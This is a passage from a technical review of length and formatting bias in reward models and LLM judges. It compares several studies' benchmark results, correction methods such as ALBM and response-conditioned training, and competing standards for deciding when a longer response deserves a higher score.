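A better hard-split score can also come from a weaker preference for formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They used the pairs to find ten features in a reward model's internal activity that respond to formatting, then suppressed those features during scoring. Accuracy on the hard split rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Since the pairs barely differed in length, formatting probably accounts for a substantial part of the failures on that split.

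Wang, Donoway and Murfet's weights, by contrast, seem to depend mainly on length. Pairs tended to receive less weight when the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or had more lists or headings. But the link with lists and headings almost disappeared among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed in length by fewer than 30 words.

RM-Bench's usual hard-split score averages one comparison between the concise and plain detailed versions with two in which the wrong response has Markdown. Two methods can therefore improve the score in different ways. To measure length bias, it would be better to use only the first comparison, which leaves out Markdown.

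### Arithmetic answers and a reversed bias

Fein and colleagues avoid most of the formatting problem by using arithmetic. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. For each problem, they took one correct solution and one incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much more verbose, raising the average to 477 words.

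Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct ones. If length didn't matter, it would be equally accurate with both:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
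| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, is biased toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, but it usually picks the correct answer when that answer is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B does little better than guessing when the correct answer is verbose.

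The verbose answer may deserve a lower score than the concise correct answer, since nobody wants 477 words on a simple sum. But the comparison here is with an incorrect answer, and it's much harder to argue that the verbose answer deserves a lower score than that.

A more serious objection is that some of the verbose answers may be wrong. Fein and colleagues verified the answers from the original solutions but report no such check for the rewrites. They prompted a small model to add more explanation, detail and context while keeping the same answer, and it could easily have made a mistake in the extra working.

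Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole result. If a reward model picks at random when both answers are wrong, about 80% of the rewrites would have to be wrong to explain AllenAI-Llama-8B's fall from 81.2% to 56.2%, but only about 30% to explain Skywork-Llama-8B's fall. Both models scored the same rewrites, so the two figures can't both be right.

Fein and colleagues correct for length by using a probe to remove the direction in which a model's average activity differs between verbose and concise correct answers. This raises accuracy with verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. If individual arithmetic mistakes had caused the low scores, removing a direction shared by all the rewrites shouldn't have helped so much. But that direction may also include other features the rewrites have in common, such as a rambling style.

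The same correction lowers DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose answers from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its 45.8% with concise ones. This removes the length bias, but the model still can't pick out a correct solution. The correction makes little difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The design lacks a fourth answer that is both verbose and incorrect. Adding one would show whether the newer models penalise length regardless of correctness. If they do, they should be especially good at rejecting long wrong answers. If they penalise only long correct answers, the explanation must be something other than length.

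### A penalty for length and a positive correlation

These newer reward models still give longer responses higher scores on average. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts and responses, the correlation between score and length is 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.369 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model that penalises verbose arithmetic most.

There is no contradiction, because the correlation on RewardBench 2 pools responses to different prompts. Take a reward model that scores four responses like this:

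| Prompt | Length in words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 50 | 1.0 |
| Simple question | 100 | 0.9 |
| Request for a detailed plan | 300 | 3.0 |
| Request for a detailed plan | 400 | 2.8 |

The longer response gets the lower score for both prompts, but the correlation between length and reward across all four responses is 0.94.

Even among responses to the same prompt, reward can rise with length when length itself lowers the reward. If every extra 100 words lowers the reward by 0.2, but the better quality that usually accompanies them raises it by 0.5, the reward still rises by 0.3. A verbose rewrite that adds 100 words without improving quality would lower the reward by 0.2.

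Fein and colleagues also measured correlations among 64 responses to the same prompt, using open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and arithmetic problems from GSM8K:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
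| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The correlations are much weaker within a prompt, as one would expect if much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts. AllenAI-Llama-8B fits this explanation best, because its correlation changes sign. However, the columns aren't strictly comparable, since they use different responses and the pooled figures are rank correlations.

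The last column also limits the claim that newer models penalise length, because the scores of all four newer models are almost unrelated to length among ordinary solutions to the same arithmetic problem. The penalty appears when a solution is nearly three times as long as the original. The models may penalise only extreme length, or they may penalise the over-explained style of the rewrites. Testing rewrites of 200, 300 and 400 words would help to tell which. If the penalty grew steadily with the word count, length would be the better explanation.

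### Expansion and truncation pairs

*Judging the Judges* tests LLM judges with two kinds of pairs. In the 50 expansion pairs, one version is meant to have more words but no new facts. The base responses average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. In the 25 truncation pairs, one response is a complete answer averaging 485 words, and the other is the same answer cut to about 182 words at the end of a sentence.

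A judge that follows only length should choose the longer response in both truncation and expansion pairs. A judge that follows quality should choose the complete answer over the truncated one, but have no preference between the original and expanded answers or slightly prefer the original. A judge that follows neither should have no preference in expansion pairs and choose the complete answer in about half of the truncation pairs.

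The expansion score in the next table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Expansion score | Complete answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Each of the five judges follows length, quality or both. GPT-4o and Claude come closest to following quality alone. The other three clearly tend to choose longer responses, but the truncation pairs alone can't show that they also recognise quality, because a judge that only counted words would choose the complete answer in every pair.

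In both expansion and truncation pairs, the longer response is on average about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one, so a judge that considered only relative length would choose it about equally often in both. If ties count as half, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.40 on expansion pairs means that it chose the longer response in 70% of them, compared with 100% of truncation pairs. Its choices therefore seem to depend on completeness as well as length. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 72% and 88%, but with so few pairs, chance could explain that difference.

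This comparison is rough because the truncation pairs have a larger difference in word count and some expansion pairs may differ very little. The complete answer also always came first, although that probably didn't help these judges much, since they favoured neither position strongly.

The judges' preferences also depend on their instructions. When they had to reason step by step and score each response against a rubric, GPT-4o's expansion score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. This may be because a rubric with criteria such as completeness encourages judges to credit added detail. With 50 pairs, some of the change could also be chance.

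### Short right answers against long wrong reasoning

The expansion and truncation pairs don't include a short right answer and a long wrong one. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, test this combination with questions about images, such as geometry problems with a diagram. In some pairs the right answer comes with short reasoning and the wrong one with long reasoning, and in others it is the reverse. The table shows how often six judges chose the right answer:

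| Judge | Right answer has short reasoning | Right answer has long reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 47.4% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5, no thinking | 42.2% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 56.5% |

GPT-5 without thinking and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B have almost the same average score, but GPT-5 tends to choose long reasoning and Qwen3-VL-4B tends to choose short reasoning. A test whose right answers were all short would have made Qwen3-VL-4B look far better than GPT-5, and one whose right answers were all long would have made it look far worse.

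The short and long reasoning differ in more than length. The short reasoning came from four models and the long reasoning from only two of them, so a judge may be reacting to a model's style. The two columns also use different questions, because the researchers needed questions with the right mix of answers. But every judge saw the same questions, so their difficulty can't easily explain differences of more than 30 points in opposite directions.

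Another task removes all reasoning from the right answer, leaving only a short statement such as "Final Answer: X", and pairs it with a wrong answer that includes a full chain of reasoning from a strong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer in 23.3% of these pairs, GPT-5 without thinking in 9.1%, and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%, all far below the 50% expected from random choice.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of length bias, but it may have other causes. They chose questions for which none of the models they sampled, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, had produced a correct chain of reasoning, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either. A judge that can't work out the answer has some reason to prefer an argument to a bare assertion, regardless of the argument's length.

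A simple control would remove the reasoning from both responses, leaving two bare answers. If GPT-4.1 still chose the right answer in only 4% of pairs, the cause would be its own error about which answer is right. If it chose the right answer half the time, the reasoning must have lowered its accuracy. A further version with the wrong reasoning cut to one or two sentences would show whether the length of the argument matters or only its presence.

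Chen and colleagues also used the crossed design for training. They generated short and long reasoning, both right and wrong, and paired every kind of right answer with every kind of wrong one, so that length alone couldn't predict the label. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 26.2% accuracy across all the length tasks after training on 142,000 ordinary comparisons, and 34.2% when 13,000 of the new comparisons were added. Both accuracies are low mostly because of the pairs with bare answers, which make up more than half of the length tasks.

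## When length is part of quality

Arithmetic suits a crossed design because, as Fein and colleagues point out, a solution can be shortened or lengthened without becoming wrong. Most prompts, however, have no answer key. If a user asks for advice on changing careers, a preference for the longer response could be bias or good judgement, and a diagnostic suite needs a standard for telling them apart. Researchers use at least four such standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same reward model.

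### Four standards for one question

Suppose a user asks: "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Just the time, please." The short right answer is "Ten minutes." The long right answer has 30 words:

> Boil it for ten minutes. The yolk will then be firm all the way through, and cooling the egg in cold water straight away helps to prevent a grey-green ring.

Two wrong answers say three minutes, one in each style. Suppose also that 70% of a panel of readers prefer the long right answer to the short one because they like the tip about cold water. Three invented reward models give these scores:

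| | Short, right | Long, right | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Model A adds 0.4 for length, Model B ignores length, and Model C subtracts 0.6. Whether they pass depends on the standard:

| Standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: length has no effect on the score | Fails | Passes | Fails |
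| Correctness: length never lets a wrong answer beat a right one | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Votes: the model prefers the length that most readers prefer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Fit: the model prefers the length that this prompt calls for | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Model A's preference for the long right answer is a bias by the neutrality standard but sound by the voting standard. Only Model C's scores reflect the request for "just the time", but they also rank the wrong answer "Three minutes" above the long right answer. A measure of quality therefore has to include correctness as well as fit to the request.

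Neutrality to length is the easiest standard to test, because any gap in reward between the long and short versions counts against the model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on removing length bias, treats length as a confounding factor and presents a more uniform spread of rewards across lengths as an improvement. By this standard, though, a reward model should give the same score to a 100-word cover letter and a 300-word one, even when the user asked for 300 words.

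Fein and colleagues reject "global length neutrality" as a target. They instead want length to have no effect on whether the correct answer wins, and by this standard they found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity. The standard is hard to dispute but lenient, because Model A passes it even though best-of-N selection with Model A would choose the long correct answer over the short correct one every time.

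Bharadwaj and colleagues apply the voting standard when they use the human skew rate as their target. The standard's weakness in the egg example is that the voters, who are not the user, liked a tip the user had already declined.

Fit comes closest to what the user wants, but someone has to work out which length fits, and that can vary between readers. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a preference dataset with simulated readers. Chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths overall, but the chosen ones tend to be longer for readers described as AI professors. The paper suggests that this may come from an assumption that professors want every available detail, so the pattern is weak evidence about real professors. It still shows that an average length difference near zero can hide groups with different preferences.

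### Sorting prompts by whether length matters

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build a reward model around the idea that a response's length should fit the prompt. They argue that existing corrections lose accuracy because they suppress length equally for every prompt. They call a prompt "length-sensitive" if users want a longer, more detailed response, and "length-neutral" if users want a direct one. They give "Explain to me like I'm five" as an example of the first and a question about what makes garlic spicy as an example of the second. The terms are a little misleading, since a user who wants a direct answer is not neutral about length. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old may also call for simpler words more than extra ones.

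Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three small output layers on top of a shared language model. One produces a quality score $r_Q$, one a length score $r_L$, and one reads only the prompt and produces a weight $w$ for the length score. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Training pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to. It also keeps the weights of the layers that produce the two scores orthogonal, which makes the layers less likely to use the same information. ODIN, an earlier two-headed reward model, separates quality and length in a similar way but discards the length score. ALBM keeps the length score and learns from the preference data how much it should count for each kind of prompt.

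To test the method, Bu and colleagues needed to separate length-sensitive prompts from length-neutral ones, which they did using the preference labels rather than by reading the prompts. They put a record in the length-neutral group if the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, and in the length-sensitive group otherwise. The same prompt could therefore land in either group, depending on which two responses it came with.

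The table gives their results on WebGPT, with Vicuna-7B as the underlying language model. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, give $q$ and $\ell$ from the formulas in the crossed design, with the response people chose in place of the right answer. Here $\ell$ is the weight of length, and $q$ is the weight of whatever else people's choices reflect.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures, "length-neutral" | Failures, "length-sensitive" | $q$ | $\ell$ |
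|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Length balancing and ODIN both lower accuracy and more than double the failures on length-sensitive records. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection, but the way the records are grouped makes much of the increase inevitable. As with easy and hard comparisons, any method that weakens a preference for length will do worse where the longer response won and better where the shorter one won, whether or not the preference was warranted.

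Some loss of accuracy is also unavoidable. If the standard model kept its $q$ of 0.42 but ignored length completely, its accuracy would be about 60% according to the formula, which accounts for roughly two points of the drop. The remaining drop, about one point for length balancing and two and a half for ODIN, suggests that these methods also made the model slightly worse at recognising whatever else people liked. ALBM's higher $q$ suggests that it made the model slightly better at this.

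*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* splits its test data in the same way but draws the opposite conclusion. Its method lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where the shorter one was. The paper treats the drop as evidence that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut, whereas Bu and colleagues would count it as extra failures on length-sensitive prompts. However, the paper's limitations section questions whether human preferences are really independent of length, partly because some users explicitly ask for longer responses.

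Settling this disagreement requires knowing why the longer responses won, which the numbers don't show. The drop in accuracy is a real loss if those responses won by answering more of the question, but an improvement if they won because their length impressed the annotators.

Bu and colleagues have better evidence that the two groups contain different kinds of prompts. They trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the policy trained on the standard one:

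| Policy trained with | Length-sensitive: won / lost | Length-neutral: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | 20% / 56% | 30% / 34% |
| ODIN | 26% / 40% | 30% / 22% |
| ALBM | 40% / 30% | 34% / 26% |

These are new responses, so the original labels don't decide the outcome. The ODIN policy's responses were about a fifth shorter than the standard policy's, and it lost in one group and won in the other. If GPT-4o simply favoured length, ODIN should have lost in both. The prompts in the length-sensitive group probably do call for longer responses more often, even though the sorting is crude. The ALBM policy's responses were 13% shorter than the standard policy's, and it won in both groups.

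ALBM's accuracy advantage is less secure. It was more accurate than length balancing and ODIN in all four additional tests, two on other datasets and two with other underlying models. But the standard reward model was more accurate than ALBM in three of the four. With Llama 3 8B, for example, ALBM scored 63.3% and the standard model 64.5%. ALBM loses less accuracy than other corrections do, but anyone who judges reward models by agreement with the labels would have little reason to switch from the standard model.

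Another problem is that ALBM learns the weights $w(x)$ from the same human choices that may contain the bias. If annotators tended to reward padding in answers about history, ALBM would learn that history questions call for long answers. Bu and colleagues also compare the influence of length on the model with the correlation between length and human ratings in several forum categories, including academia, cooking and legal advice. ALBM follows the human pattern more closely than ODIN does. This is a good result if the standard is agreement with human ratings, but it shows that ALBM matches length to the question only if those ratings reflect the length each question needed.

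### Prompts that state a length

Length is most clearly part of quality when the prompt includes a word limit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use such prompts in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* to test whether reward models that react strongly to length can also follow a length instruction.

They trained reward models on human rankings of chatbot responses, starting from six versions of Qwen and Llama. They then replaced every prompt in the test data with the words "empty prompt", or with a prompt from a different record. The reward models still preferred the same response in 85% to 92% of cases, so the prompt had little influence on their choices. This alone doesn't show that length affected the choices, since a fluent response would probably beat a garbled one under any prompt. But accuracy varied greatly with length in three of the models.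 It was between 88% and 96% when the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one, and between 9% and 18% when it was much shorter.

To test how reward models handle length instructions, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of a response with the same meaning but different lengths. They then added an instruction with a word count between the two. If the versions had 80 and 140 words, for instance, the prompt might ask for an answer in 100 words or less, and only the shorter version would comply. The reward models picked the compliant version about half the time.

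A model that always picked the longer version would get this result if the test had equal numbers of minimum and maximum lengths, because it would be right about every minimum and wrong about every maximum. The finding is consistent with a reward model whose scores rise with length regardless of what the user asked for. Such a model fails the fit standard even when nobody could dispute the right length.

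One remedy is to add word limits to the prompts in the training data and label the response that complies as chosen. This raised accuracy on the limits to between 85% and 95%, but accuracy on the content of responses stayed about the same or fell. The method can reverse the original label when the better response breaks the limit, so the model learns to check compliance at the expense of content.

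Cai and colleagues instead keep the response fixed and change the prompt. Suppose the chosen response has 150 words and the rejected one 80. They create two new comparisons:

- The 150-word response should score higher with the original prompt than with a version that asks for 100 words or less, because it breaks that limit.
- The 80-word response should score higher with a version that asks for 100 words or less than with the original prompt, because it meets that limit.

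If $x^{\text{broken}}$ is a prompt with a limit that the chosen response breaks and $x^{\text{met}}$ one with a limit that the rejected response meets, the loss for these comparisons is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x^{\text{broken}},y^+)\big) - \lambda \log\sigma\big(r(x^{\text{met}},y^-) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Training also includes the ordinary comparisons. Both sides of each new comparison contain the same response, so a fixed bonus for length cancels out and can't reduce the loss. The model has to relate the length of the response to the instruction.

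Both kinds of comparison are necessary. When Cai and colleagues used only comparisons in which a response broke the length limit, the model lowered its score whenever a prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it. Using only one kind left accuracy on length instructions below 50%.

To measure how well the models judge content, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the rejected response longer in one version and the chosen response longer in the other. A model that followed only length would score 50%. The standard reward models scored between 54% and 61%, ODIN between 56% and 68%, and the response-conditioned models between about 70% and 73%. The response-conditioned models' scores hardly changed when a response appeared at three different lengths with no word limit in the prompt.

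This combines two of the standards. The reward model is trained to respect a stated length, and it comes close to neutrality when the prompt doesn't state one. That is a sensible compromise, but it covers only part of what fit requires, because all the instructions in the training data give a number of words. People can also signal the length they want without giving a number, as in "Just the time, please" or a question from somebody who is obviously in a hurry.

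The human check has a similar limit. Twenty volunteers judged ten test pairs each and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. Because they had been told to disregard length and format, their answers are good evidence that the rewriting preserved the ranking by content, but not evidence of whether they would have minded the extra words.

### Whether equal-quality pairs exist

Neutrality and the algebra behind matched pairs both assume that a long and a short response can be equally good. The algebra isolates $b$, the reward for length alone, only when the two responses are equal in quality.

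There is a good argument that, in open-ended writing, pairs of responses that differ in length but not in quality barely exist. Added words may supply a fact, which is the benefit that Hu and colleagues try to capture as information mass, or they may make an existing fact easier to follow. If they do neither, they waste the reader's time and make the response worse. The two responses would be equally good only if the benefit of the added words exactly offset the time they take to read.

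The value of extra length also depends on the reader. Suppose someone asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works, and the longer response spends 60 extra words explaining what interest is. After accounting for reading time, the explanation adds 0.5 points of quality for a first-time buyer and subtracts 0.5 for an accountant. A panel with equal numbers of each would split its votes evenly, and a diagnostic suite would record the responses as equally good, even though every panel member prefers one of them.

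If this is right, $b$ has no clear meaning for such a prompt. The time a response takes to read is part of its quality, so nobody can change its length while holding everything that matters constant. Better rewriting would not help, because even a rewrite that changes only what it is supposed to change has this problem.

A defender of matched pairs can reply that the two responses in a pair don't need to be equal in quality, as long as readers agree on which is better or agree that the longer one is no better. If 95 of 100 readers prefer the short version, a reward model that scores the long one higher is wrong, even if nobody has measured how much worse the long version is.

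This reply works well for arithmetic and short facts. The first-time buyer and the accountant will agree that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and that an answer of 1991 is worse at any length. But they are agreeing about which answer is right, so their agreement supports the correctness standard better than neutrality. They might still disagree about whether "1989" is better than a paragraph with the same date and some background. Most people would probably prefer just the number as the answer to a sum, but a pupil learning long division may want every step.

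Restricting a suite to pairs with broad agreement works much less well for advice and explanation, because people rarely agree about length there. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three voters disagreed on most of the length pairs. The restriction would remove most of the suite's ordinary material, and the remaining pairs would probably be extreme, such as one with a response that repeats itself three times. A reward model could judge all of those correctly and still strongly prefer the moderate padding that chatbots actually write.

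It is also expensive to establish that readers agree. If 60% of all readers prefer the short version of some response, five randomly chosen readers will be unanimous with probability

$$0.6^5 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.09$$

So if a suite keeps every pair with five matching votes, it will include about one in eleven of these contested pairs. Requiring ten matching votes would reduce that to fewer than one in a hundred, but it would double the cost of the votes.

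### Testing fit without equal quality

The comparisons that Cai and colleagues use for training suggest another kind of test, one that works even when the two responses differ in quality. Researchers could take one short and one long response and score both under two prompts, one that clearly calls for brevity and one that clearly calls for detail. The quantity of interest is how much the preference for the long response changes:

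$$\big[R(x_{\text{detail}}, y_{\text{long}}) - R(x_{\text{detail}}, y_{\text{short}})\big] - \big[R(x_{\text{brief}}, y_{\text{long}}) - R(x_{\text{brief}}, y_{\text{short}})\big]$$

Suppose a reward model scores the same long and short responses under two prompts: "I'm buying my first home. Explain fixed-rate mortgages in detail" and "I'm an accountant. Remind me in one sentence what a fixed-rate mortgage is". The result is the long response's lead over the short one under the first prompt minus its lead under the second. A model that adds 0.4 for length under both prompts gets zero. One that scores the long response 0.5 higher under the first prompt and 0.3 lower under the second gets 0.8. Any merit or flaw that a response has under both prompts cancels out, including a garbled sentence or an especially helpful example.

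A fixed bonus for length also cancels out, so the test can show whether a reward model responds to the requested length but not whether it favours long responses overall. A model could get the same 0.8 by scoring the long response 1.0 higher under the first prompt and 0.2 higher under the second, where the user asked for one sentence. Researchers would therefore also have to check that the short response scores higher under the second prompt. They would need prompts that make the desired length obvious, and many real prompts don't. Someone who asks only "Should I rent or buy?" could be the first-time buyer or the accountant.
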